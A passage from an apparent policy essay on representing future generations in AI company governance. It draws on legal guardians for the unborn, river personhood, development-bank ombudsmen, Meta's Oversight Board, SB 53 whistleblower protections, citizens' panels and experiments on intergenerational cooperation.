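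Lawyers abroad have praised the ruling ever since, but it had little practical effect. The court did not cancel any licences. It said the children would first have to add the companies to the case, which Oposa had tried to avoid. They never pursued the case further in the trial court. The children were living citizens with rights of their own, so the court could probably have heard them without mentioning the unborn.

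The lawsuit may have achieved more than the ruling. By March 1994, Oposa reported, only about 27 companies still had logging licences. The government had banned commercial logging in the oldest forests from 1992, a year before the Supreme Court ruled, so the ruling cannot have caused the ban. Oposa thought that officials who already agreed with him had used the case as an excuse to act. He valued such lawsuits mainly for forcing an issue onto the political agenda, and warned that a victory after thirty years would be worthless if the forests had gone.

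The Philippines later wrote the idea into its court rules, which allow any citizen to enforce environmental laws on behalf of "generations yet unborn". In a case decided by the country's Supreme Court in 2015, two women sued as the "legal guardians" of whales and dolphins threatened by oil exploration. The court ruled against the oil contract but decided that the animals did not need standing. According to the passage quoted in Project Jurisprudence's *Petitioner dolphins, other mammals WIN case* (2018), any Filipino could already sue as a steward of nature. This lets many more people sue, but they do not have to show that they would represent the unborn well.

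One of the judges thought the court had become too generous. In his concurring opinion, Leonen (2015), in *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes*, objected to "feigned representation". He would prefer to abandon the *Oposa* precedent altogether. Failing that, he would allow people to sue for the unborn only under four conditions:

- The lawsuit has a clear legal basis.
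- It concerns an existing legal right.
- Nobody in the group represented, including those not yet born, could have an opposing interest.
- A catastrophe is so close that the court must act immediately.

Leonen worried that a judgment today could stop later generations from making their own arguments. Stone saw it as an advantage of guardians that a final judgment protects the defendant from endless lawsuits. But if the guardian argued badly, people born later would have to live with the result. A court could reduce this danger by letting a guardian win temporary protection for future people but not permanently give up their rights.

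### The Amazon, the Whanganui and the Ganges

Bertram (2022) compared ten climate lawsuits in *‘For You Will (Still) Be Here Tomorrow’* and described a growing willingness to engage with disputes between generations. Colombia's Supreme Court issued one of the boldest such rulings in April 2018, after twenty-five children and young adults sued over deforestation. The court declared the Colombian Amazon a "subject of rights". It gave the government four months to produce a plan against deforestation and five months to draw up an "intergenerational pact" with the claimants, scientists and affected communities.

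But the court did not appoint a guardian with staff and money to see that this happened. A year later the claimants went back to court because the government had missed its deadlines. Deforestation in the region fell sharply in 2023, when a new government and an armed group that controlled much of the forest both discouraged clearing. It rose again in 2024. It is hard to credit the ruling with either change.

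New Zealand gave the Whanganui River permanent representatives. Māori communities along the river petitioned and sued over it for more than a century before signing a settlement with the government, *Ruruku Whakatupua* (2014). The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* put the settlement into law. It recognises the river, from the mountains to the sea, as a legal person called Te Awa Tupua.

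Two people hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "human face". The Crown (the national government) nominates one, and the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate the other. Environment Guide's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act* explains that they speak for the river, look after its health and act as landowner for the parts of the riverbed that it now owns. They must act only in the river's interests. The Whanganui Chronicle described the office as a single role that represents neither the Crown nor the iwi.

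The Crown also put NZ$30 million into a fund for the river. Guardians serve three-year terms. RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new ‘face and voice’ of Whanganui River* reported that Keria Ponga had replaced Tariana Turia, one of the first two guardians. The office has attracted little of the hostility that led to the closure of Israel's commission for future generations.

This may be because the guardians have limited power over other people. They can advise, object and take part in planning decisions, but the Act left existing private rights in place. A hydroelectric scheme still diverts water from the river's headwaters. The guardians' record is therefore better evidence that guardians can last than that they can stop a powerful company.

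On the day New Zealand's Act became law, 20 March 2017, judges in the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons too. They named three officials as the rivers' guardians, including the state's chief secretary and its top lawyer. The state government objected that the rivers also flow through other states, and that flood victims might sue the guardians for damages. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July 2017.

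The officials in Uttarakhand were supposed to protect the rivers partly from the government they worked for, but the court gave them no fund for this and they had no authority downstream. New Zealand had settled most of these questions before appointing anyone. This was easier because its whole river lies in one country and the people with the strongest claims to speak for it could agree on a process. Humanity is more like the Ganges, since it is spread across many countries and the people who might speak for it would find it harder to agree on a process.

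### Why humanity is a difficult ward

An unborn child in a family trust has fairly simple interests. More money is usually better than less, and the judge can ask whether a plan leaves the child better off. But people as a whole want incompatible things. In the invented example of a delayed AI release, a judge who applied the 1958 Act's test separately to the waiting patients and to everyone else could approve neither choice, because each makes one group worse off. Leonen's third condition would also rule out a guardian for everyone.

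In a family trust, a judge who cannot approve a proposed change can safely refuse it, because the old terms remain. An AI release has no equally neutral default. Refusing it deprives some people of medicines, and declining to decide leaves the choice to the company. The test of whether a decision benefits "that person" also faces the non-identity problem, because it assumes that the person would exist either way.

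Who should choose the guardian is also unclear. A Delaware judge would be more independent than the company, but people in Manila have no more influence over Delaware's judges than over its attorney general. Supervision can make up for some of this lack of influence. Nobody elects an orphan's guardian, and people accept this because a court can question and replace the guardian. A guardian for humanity would need at least the same supervision, and people in other countries would need some way to ask for a replacement.

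The last difficulty is that no court has authority over everyone affected. A Delaware court could block a release by OpenAI Group or Anthropic, because both are Delaware corporations. But its judgment would not settle the rights of people elsewhere, and a guardian in India or France might ask a local court for the opposite order. Stone foresaw a similar problem, in which one guardian represents a stream, another the whole river system and perhaps a third, appointed by an international court, the entire water cycle. He suggested moving such cases to the court responsible for the largest ward under serious threat. No international court could take over a case against a private AI company.

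### Several guardians, or one for a single decision

A court could appoint separate guardians for groups whose interests conflict. One might speak for patients waiting for new medicines, another for workers who could lose their jobs, and a third for people born after 2050. Each guardian would have a more coherent set of interests to defend, and the judge would hear the competing arguments rather than a compromise that a single guardian had reached in private.

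American courts have also had to protect future claimants in asbestos cases. Asbestos-related disease can appear decades after exposure, so a company may owe money both to people who are already ill and to people who do not yet know that they will be. Large payments to the first group could leave too little for the second. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court rejected a settlement partly because the same representatives had negotiated for both groups. Federal bankruptcy law lets a company move its asbestos claims into a trust that also binds future claimants, but only if the court appoints someone to represent them.

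This is probably the closest working model for a guardian of people harmed by a technology, since the representative negotiates for strangers nobody can identify. Its familiar weakness is that the company often proposes the representative. The representatives also argue over a limited sum of money, which a judge can divide. The release of a dangerous model can't be divided that way, though a company might at first give the model only to medical researchers.

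Even with more guardians, the judge must decide how much weight to give each one. Whoever draws up the list of groups also has a lot of influence. If three guardians spoke for groups that would gain from a fast release and one spoke for future people, the case for delay would look weaker than it is.

Appointing a guardian for a single decision avoids some of the problems with appointments. The court would define the question, pay the guardian to answer it and end the job when the case was over. A guardian who did not hope for reappointment would have less reason to please anyone. But a temporary guardian would lack the long experience that Stone valued, and could easily miss something in thousands of pages of test results. The arrangement suits decisions that take months, such as a restructuring, much better than a release planned for next week.

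### What a guardian could argue about an AI company's mission

A guardian appointed for a single case can act only if there is a case to join. Under present law, that case would usually have to be brought by someone else with standing, such as an attorney general, a donor or a shareholder with a large enough stake.

Once in court, the guardian could be most useful when the other parties wanted to settle. For example, a donor with conditions like Musk's might drop a case in return for a promise to publish more technology, whether or not publishing it was safe. A guardian could tell the judge how the settlement would harm people who had no part in negotiating it.

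The guardian could also argue that directors had ignored part of the mission. For example, if the Anthropic board's papers on a major release covered only the next two years, the directors would have overlooked the word "long-term" in the company's purpose. At OpenAI, a guardian could look for evidence that revenue had influenced a safety decision. If the possible harm was irreversible, the guardian could ask for a short delay while the court examined the evidence.

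A guardian, like the enforcer of a purpose trust, would find it much harder to challenge a carefully considered release. In *Oposa*, Justice Florentino Feliciano agreed with the result but thought that a right to a balanced and healthful ecology was too general to decide a case, and that the children should identify a more specific right. "The benefit of all humanity" is even more general. A guardian would have a stronger case if the company had broken a specific promise, such as by skipping a required risk assessment.

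The 1958 Act suggests a more practical use for guardians, which is to defend the legal terms that protect a company's mission. Anthropic's trust agreement and the OpenAI Foundation's special voting rights could each include a rule that nobody may weaken them without a judge's approval. A guardian for future people would respond to any proposed change, and the company would have to show that the change left future people at least as well protected as before. The judge would compare the old and new terms, as in a family trust, and the old terms would stay in force if the company failed to make its case.

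Such a rule would make the arrangements harder to fix, but a judge could still approve improvements, including ones investors disliked. The companies would lose only the ability to decide on their own that weaker protection was good enough.

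## Ombudsmen and complaint bodies

A nurse in Manila who has no standing to sue an AI developer over its mission could still complain to an ombudsman, if the developer answered to one. An ombudsman is an independent officer who investigates complaints and recommends a remedy. Complaining usually costs nothing and requires no lawyer, and the complainant often doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. Hungary's commissioner for future generations worked partly this way.

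Courts can order the losing side to pay, but most ombudsmen can only recommend payment. Regulators enforce rules across an industry and can act before anyone complains. A company's own complaints office may be quick and helpful, but its staff work for the managers whose decisions they examine.

Britain has a commissioner who handles complaints about its financial regulators. She can recommend an apology or compensation, and the regulators must explain how they will respond, according to the Office of the Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). Some ombudsmen, such as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, have more power. Parliament set it up to settle individual complaints against financial businesses, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26*, and the service's decision binds the business if the customer accepts it.

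Both bodies mostly help people who have dealt with a financial firm. The nurse has never dealt with OpenAI or Anthropic, so she is more like a villager whose land floods because a distant bank financed a dam.

### How a complaint moves through the World Bank

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear from people harmed by public projects that it funds. In 1999 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, got a similar body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). Both examine whether the institution followed its own policies, and both report to its board rather than its managers. A complaint to the CAO usually goes through these steps:

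1. People who believe that a project has harmed them, or may do so, write to the CAO. It checks that IFC is involved and that the complaint concerns environmental or social effects.
2. CAO staff talk to the complainants and the company, and offer mediation.
3. If either side declines, or the talks fail, the CAO can investigate whether IFC broke its policies and whether this contributed to the harm.
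4. IFC's managers respond to the findings and draft an action plan, which the board is asked to approve.
5. The CAO monitors whether IFC carries out the plan.

The Inspection Panel is harder to use, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). Complainants must first raise the problem with the Bank's managers. The board must approve each investigation, and the Panel cannot recommend how to put things right. Mediation is available only after the Panel recommends an investigation.

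The CAO has a budget of about $15 million and 43 staff for 46 open cases, and the Panel has about $5 million and ten staff for ten cases. An AI ombudsman who had to understand a model's test results would probably need at least as many people per case.

### How many complaints end in a remedy

The Panel had received 186 complaints by May 2026, according to *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (IPS, 2026), by the law professors Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter. The ombudsman of the Canadian province of Alberta received 2,215 written complaints in one year, about twelve times as many (Alberta Ombudsman, *2024−2025 report reveals record number of complaints*).

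The World Bank's projects probably harm more people than the few who complain to its Inspection Panel. The task force found that many people do not know the Bank is funding a project near them, and that borrowers have no duty to tell them about the Panel. Some also struggle to read the forms or get to a computer. People harmed by an AI system could also find it hard to complain, because they may not know which company's model an employer or a bank used.

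*Do Accountability Mechanisms Remediate Harm?* summarizes complaints to such bodies at many development banks and counts how many got through each stage.

| Stage | Complaints | Share of closed complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1,897 | 100% |
| Found eligible | 710 | 37% |
| Ended in an investigation report or a mediated agreement | 495 | 26% |
| Produced a promise to act | 260 | 14% |
| Led to remedial action | 155 | 8% |

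Most complaints fail at the start. Rejection is not always unfair, since some of these complaints fall outside the body's remit. Tsutsui (2024), in *Charting the path of every single complaint*, found "huge barriers to entry" but a high chance of success for complaints that reached investigation or mediation.

The share of complaints that end in a remedy is uncertain. Accountability Counsel's *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025) examined 2,270 complaints made to 16 bodies up to 2022. It found that about 10% of closed complaints resulted in a promise that was carried out. For eligible complaints, it gives the figure as 31% in one place and 43% in another. Accountability Counsel advises complainants, so it has an interest in stronger complaint bodies, but missing public records would make anyone's count unreliable.

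A promise listed as completed may also have achieved less than that suggests. The study lists 69% of the promises in Inspection Panel cases as completed, against 50% in CAO cases. But the Panel has little power to check whether promises are kept, so the Bank's managers mostly report on their own work. In Kenya, managers reported completing every action for Maasai families displaced by a geothermal plant. They had paid for five extra houses, but community members told the researchers that 14 families had needed one.

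The CAO's own figures show a similar gap between promises and results. CAO (2025) reported that IFC had adopted 88% of the CAO's recommendations in its action plans, but that only 17% of the project-level actions had been implemented. Some of these actions were probably not due yet. Even so, an AI ombudsman should publish what a company has done about each recommendation, not just how many it has accepted.

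### The board that overruled its ombudsman

In early 2022, borrowers in Cambodia complained about six small-loan companies that IFC had financed. The 18 complainants described losing land and going hungry, and some families said their children had left school to help repay debts. IFC's managers tried to stop the investigation in 2023 but later withdrew their objection, according to ICIJ's *International Finance Corporation watchdog in turmoil following scathing report on microfinance* (2026). The CAO's report, sent to the board in October 2025, found that IFC had broken its own environmental and social policies and that this had harmed the borrowers.

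The dispute was about what those policies covered. Managers argued that the policies applied to how borrowers used a loan, while separate principles covered how people received and repaid it (Heinrich Böll Foundation, *Fragile Remedy, Tempered Hope*, 2026). The CAO thought the policies covered both. In June 2026 the board sided with the managers. IFC (2026) announced that there had been "no policy noncompliance", but that it would hire someone to help the 18 complainants renegotiate their loans.

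Janine Ferretti, the head of the CAO, announced her resignation the next day, citing the decision (Ferretti 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*). The board then told the CAO to suspend its other cases about the treatment of small-loan borrowers and to accept no new ones for the time being, as CAO (2026) reported in July.

A board needs some authority to interpret its own policies, and the managers' reading may have been sincere. The order to suspend other cases is harder to defend, because those complainants lost an independent investigation before anyone had looked at their evidence. TriplePundit's *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”* (2026), an opinion article by two advocates for complainants, called the decision to overrule the CAO unprecedented. But in July the board also approved an action plan after a CAO investigation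 of a hydropower project in Pakistan.

An AI developer could use the same argument. OpenAI's directors, for example, could accept every fact an ombudsman found and still decide that the matter did not concern "safety and security". Someone other than the company should settle disputes about what its promises cover.

The World Bank Group is also merging its complaint bodies into one. World Bank (2026) announced the merger in June and said the new body's rules would not weaken existing protections. Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) objected that the boards had approved the merger before anyone had written those rules. Bradlow and Hunter wanted a panel of three people to keep control of investigations, because three can resist pressure from managers better than one. The boards chose a single head instead, and appointed Woochong Um in November, according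 to CAO.

### What *Jam v. IFC* added

People whose complaints to an ombudsman don't resolve the problem may go to court. In 2008 IFC agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. People nearby complained that the plant damaged their fishing, water and air. The CAO found that IFC had not properly supervised the project's environmental and social effects. Bradlow and Hunter list the case as a failure because IFC ignored the finding. Budha Ismail Jam, a fisherman, and others sued IFC in Washington in 2015.

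IFC argued that it was immune. A 1945 American law gives international organisations the "same immunity" from lawsuits as foreign governments. Those governments were almost completely immune in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over some commercial activities. In February 2019 the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that the same limits on immunity apply to international organisations.

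A lower court still dismissed the villagers' case in 2020 because it was essentially about conduct in India, and their appeal failed the following year. The earlier ruling allows some future complainants to sue, but a CAO finding still does not entitle them to compensation.

It did give international lenders a reason to keep their complaint bodies credible. The task force wrote that these bodies help support the lenders' legal immunities, presumably because immunity is harder to defend if a lender's victims have no other way to seek redress.

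OpenAI and Anthropic have no such immunity to protect. The nurse lacks standing to sue, and an ombudsman's report would not change that. A law could give complainants standing to ask a judge to review a company's refusal to follow a recommendation. The judge would only need to decide whether the company had given an adequate reason.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known complaint body at a technology company is the Oversight Board, created by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The Board began hearing cases in 2020. Once users have gone through Meta's own appeals process, they can appeal to the Board against a decision to remove a post or leave it up. The Board selects a small number of cases that raise wider questions.

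Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's decision about a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It does not have to follow the Board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly. In 2023 the Board told Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts.

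The Oversight Board reported in late 2025 that Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of the board's more than 300 recommendations. This is a good record for advice that Meta could have ignored. But a clearer translation of a rule counts as much in this figure as a costly change to how Facebook works, and the board may avoid recommendations that Meta is sure to reject.

Meta pays for the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take this money back over a decision it opposes. But the money will run out, and Meta has promised further funding only through 2027. The Oversight Board therefore has reason to keep Meta's goodwill, though less than if Meta set its budget every year.

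A bigger limitation is the Oversight Board's remit, which doesn't let it stop Meta from launching a product or changing a policy. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board criticised the changes that April and said Meta had announced them hastily. In January 2026 it took its first case about a permanently banned account, which extends its work beyond single posts. An AI company could copy this model to settle disputes about blocked accounts or refused requests without giving the board any power over the company's most dangerous decisions.

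### What exists for AI companies

No country appears to have an ombudsman for AI developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggested in 2023 that the UK government explore the idea. The European Union's AI Act lets people complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken it, but the authority is a regulator that enforces European law and does not examine whether a company has kept to its mission.

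California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, provides a partial complaint channel by letting anyone report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The nurse could use this channel, but the office does not have to investigate her complaint or obtain a remedy for her.

SB 53 does more for employees, who are much more likely to know about a problem. In June 2024 a group of current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 gives them part of this:

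- It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company.
- They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.
- Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel, update the employee every month and tell their directors about reports at least every quarter.
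- If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

The main gap in SB 53 is that its special protections exclude most staff. An engineer who finds hidden test results but does not work on safety would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision may be legal. SB 53 also lacks the expert organisation that the letter asked for, so a report about a model's behaviour may go to a lawyer who cannot judge it.

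Legal protection may also not be enough to overcome the fear of speaking openly that the dismissed OpenAI researchers described. Canada has a separate body, the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner, that takes reports of wrongdoing from federal employees and investigates reprisals against them, according to its *2025–26 Annual Report*. An employee alone would find it hard to prove why they were dismissed, but a similar office for AI staff could question managers and read internal messages soon after the dismissal.

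### Complaints on behalf of people not yet born

Villagers can complain to the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) about a dam before anyone builds it, so a complaint body does not have to wait for damage. But it does need someone alive who could suffer the harm. A person born in 2100 cannot file a complaint today, and a living person who worries about them would usually not count as affected.

Later people can still benefit from earlier complaints. Accountability Counsel found that mediation tends to produce direct help, while investigations tend to change how the bank works. Mediation produced 50 of the 69 promises of cash compensation, and investigations produced 169 of the 176 promises to change a bank's procedures. Some complainants told the researchers that they wanted to stop the same thing from happening to others. Complaints can do this when harms repeat, as they do with badly planned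 dams, but they give no protection against an unprecedented catastrophe that leaves nobody to complain.

Employees could fill part of this gap, because they may see a danger years before it hurts anyone. SB 53 suits this fairly well, since an employee who reports that the company has ignored its published safety plan does not have to name a victim, living or future. Reports of danger are more restricted because they must concern a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that slowly made governments dependent on one company might leave people in 2100 much less free without causing such an incident.

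Employees who own shares are imperfect representatives of later generations, but they are useful as witnesses who can say what the company did.

An officer who can open cases without a complaint would depend less on employees' courage. The CAO opened such a case in September 2020 over allegations of child sexual abuse at Bridge International Academies, a private school chain that IFC had backed. The Alberta Ombudsman used the same kind of power to expose flaws in two health benefit programmes. Both cases, though, involved living people who could speak to investigators and benefit from a remedy.

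An ombudsman acting for future people would have to start from a promise the developer made, because no victim yet exists to complain. Suppose a developer promised to test whether later governments could switch off a model, then released it without the test. The ombudsman could prove the breach from the company's records and recommend a pause until the test was done. If the company had instead run the test and accepted a small risk in return for earlier medicines, it would have broken no promise, and the ombudsman could only offer an opinion about how much future people should count.

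Complaints from living people could also crowd out work on behalf of future people. If a chatbot had 500 million users and one in 100,000 complained, the ombudsman would receive 5,000 complaints each year, many of them urgent to the people who sent them. A deputy for future generations, like Hungary's, would keep someone assigned to this work, but would need a separate budget and the right to open cases without the ombudsman's permission.

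## Citizens' panels and people asked to speak for the future

Whoever appoints a commissioner, guardian or ombudsman can pick someone who is unlikely to cause trouble. The organisers of a citizens' panel do not have that choice, because they draw ordinary people at random from the population, a method called sortition. They then ask the panel to study a question and recommend an answer. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* describes such a panel as a "representative microcosm" of the population.

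### Why a lottery might work better than volunteers or experts

Organisers usually start by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people. Most decline, so the organisers draw again from those who accept, matching the panel to the population by age, sex, education and region. The members, often about a hundred, hear from experts and campaigners, talk in small groups over several weekends, and vote. DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes these panels, explains in *AI governance* that members look for common ground that a large majority can accept.

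Citizens' panels partly solve Olson's problem that people with too little at stake don't take part, because a panel member is paid to study the question and has one vote in a hundred instead of one in eight billion. Open consultations attract the people with the most at stake or the strongest opinions, who in this case would include investors, employees and campaigners. Experts know more, but many work for AI companies, and expertise can't settle how many deaths among today's patients would justify a lower risk of catastrophe later. Companies would also find it hard to lobby panel members in advance, because nobody knows who they will be.

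Random selection can still leave out small groups. A group that makes up 5% of a country would be missing from fewer than one in a hundred panels of 100 people. But the nurse's country, the Philippines, has only about 1.4% of the world's population, so a panel of 100 people drawn from the whole world would have roughly a one in four chance of including no one from there.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that panels are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will bear, because these decisions benefit from slow discussion, but less suited to handling urgent technical incidents. Its example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose 150 members turned a long-term emissions target into 149 detailed proposals. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", but he immediately rejected three,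 and his government weakened many others.

A lottery also can't select anyone who will be born in 2100. Experiments can partly test whether living panel members would protect such people.

### Voting to leave something for the next group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues designed a game for *Cooperating with the future* (2014) in which being careful helps only the people who play later:

1. Five people share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20.
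2. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group of five.
3. If they take more, the pool stays empty and all later groups get nothing.
4. After each group, there is an 80% chance that another follows.

When people chose individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, of the 18 pools that had a second group, only 4 survived the first group, and none lasted until the fourth. In 20 more games, each person proposed an amount and everyone received the median (the middle of the five proposals). All 20 pools survived for as long as the game continued.

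Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Suppose that in a group of five, careful people want 10 units each and greedy people want 20. If people choose individually, one greedy person brings the total to 60 and empties the pool. Under median voting, three careful people are enough to save it. If 68% of people are careful, a random group of five has about a 15% chance of being all careful, but an 81% chance of including at least three careful people. People also became more careful when they voted, with 88% proposing a fair share. Hauser and colleagues think that voting reassured people who were willing to sacrifice but feared that others would not.

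But the vote had to bind everyone. In another version, three members followed the median of their own votes while the other two took as much as they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated thousands of pools from the participants' choices and found that only 1.5% lasted 15 groups, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five people.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023) later found the same main result in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, which tested 415 online workers with a stricter limit of 40 units. They told some groups only that the limit was between 30 and 50, and voting still preserved most pools. Another 316 recruits could not choose because an earlier group had already emptied their pool.

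Other ways of restraining people may work less well. Lohse and Waichman (2020) let group members punish one another in a similar game, with only partial success (*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*). Balmford and colleagues also cite evidence that cooperation can fall when people elect representatives to decide for them.

Voting works in these games because most people are fairly generous. A selfish majority would vote to empty the pool, and no one would be responsible for objecting.

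### Asking one person to speak for later groups

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed asking people to speak for future generations, a method now known as future design. In the Intergenerational Foundation's *Designing the world with future generations in mind* (2022), he recalls suggesting it about ten years earlier, at a dinner after a seminar in Massachusetts. He compares it to an Iroquois practice of making important decisions as if from seven generations ahead. School of International Futures' *The Promise of Future Design* describes the method's central idea as using imaginary future people as proxies for real ones.

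Researchers tested the idea in 2014 with students at Kochi University of Technology in Japan. They put the students in groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five. Each group in turn had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group in each chain chose between 3,600 yen and 2,700 yen, and taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen. In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of later groups, although this person was paid from the same money as the others.

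Groups with a member asked to speak for the future chose the sustainable option 21 times out of 35 (60%), compared with 7 times out of 25 (28%) for groups without one.

Most of the speakers who were told to argue for later groups did so. By the end of the discussion, 54% of the other members favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a speaker. Having a speaker seemed to help most when at least one member of the group had scored as less generous in a questionnaire. When all three members were generous, about half the groups chose the sustainable option with or without a speaker.

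The size of the effect is uncertain. Professors ran the sessions and the participants were students, so some may have done what they thought the professors wanted. Each group could see the earlier groups' choices on a whiteboard, so the 60 decisions came from only 12 independent chains. The sustainable choice also cost each person just 300 yen, about three dollars at the time.

Local governments in Japan have since used the method for real planning. In 2015, organisers in the northern town of Yahaba began asking some residents to plan as if they lived in 2060, while others spoke as themselves. The residents speaking for 2060 tended to suggest more ambitious projects, and the others concentrated on existing problems. The trials show that ordinary people can take on the role outside a laboratory, but nobody can check for decades whether the people of 2060 like the plans.

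The results may also depend on where people live. When researchers ran a version of the Kochi game in Bangladesh, villagers chose the sustainable option much more often than city residents did.

A bigger difficulty in applying these results to AI is that the games made it obvious what later groups would want. Even when Balmford and colleagues hid the exact limit, taking less was always better for the next group. Someone speaking for people in 2100 about an AI release would have to judge whether those people would care more about getting medicines sooner or about a lower risk of catastrophe, and the speaker might simply give their own opinion. The role could make panel members think about future people without helping them judge more accurately what those people would want.

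### What AI companies have asked the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked members of the public how their models should behave, but neither has handed over a decision.

| Exercise | Who took part | What came of it | Did the result bind the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | An experimental model, and later one new principle for Claude | No |
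| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI grants, 2023 | Ten teams, with $100,000 each | Trials of ways to consult people | No |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Changes to the written rules for its models | No |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Published findings | No |

The 2023 exercise at Anthropic came closest to letting the public write the rules. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written set of principles. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that looks for ways to give the public influence over AI, presented the project as a pilot in its announcement, *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast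 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275.

They then sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. This stops a large group from imposing principles that a smaller one strongly dislikes.

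About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias than Anthropic's in all nine categories tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. Anthropic later used the research to add a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

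Huang and colleagues still made many of the choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's own principles, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. They also removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not do that. AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a practical question. The researchers disclosed these decisions and published the data, so outsiders can check them. The participants cast only about 34 votes each and never met, so this was closer to a survey than to a citizens' panel.

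OpenAI's survey, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), covered more countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts. An OpenAI model also ranked the answers, using the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The participants' and model's rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Researchers and AI models turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

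According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience, but refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on erotica for adults. Participants had supported allowing both. The refusal seems reasonable, since people who rank one answer at a time can't easily see the danger of a machine writing millions of personalized political messages. A panel with time to hear evidence might have reached the same conclusion, but in this case the company overruled the public on the kind of question it had asked them.

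OpenAI admitted that its choice of prompts had shaped the results and that it had not shown participants its final proposals. It says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in such methods "to help keep humanity in control".

Anthropic's interviews reached far more people. Its *Societal Impacts* page says that the company invited Claude users to describe their hopes and fears about AI, and its public benefit report says that these users lived in 159 countries. But they were volunteers rather than a representative sample, and people who had never used Claude could not take part.

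California has consulted the public without relying on a company. In May 2026, the state opened an online discussion of AI to every resident, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office. Holding companies accountable for harm was one of the three themes with the strongest support. These participants were volunteers too, and their recommendations don't bind the state, but a state can turn such recommendations into laws that companies must obey.

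### Giving a panel real power over a developer

*Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) proposes grading how far an organisation has moved towards democratic decisions. The companies' exercises would probably get low grades, because the companies chose the questions and made the final decisions. They asked how a chatbot should answer, but not whether to release a more dangerous model or how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf.

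Some critics also doubt that panels deserve so much attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated on choosing people by lottery and having them deliberate, and that AI companies have paid for some of this research. A panel normally dissolves after it reports, so its members can't campaign or go to court if the company ignores them. Panels therefore need to be combined with a body that continues after they dissolve.

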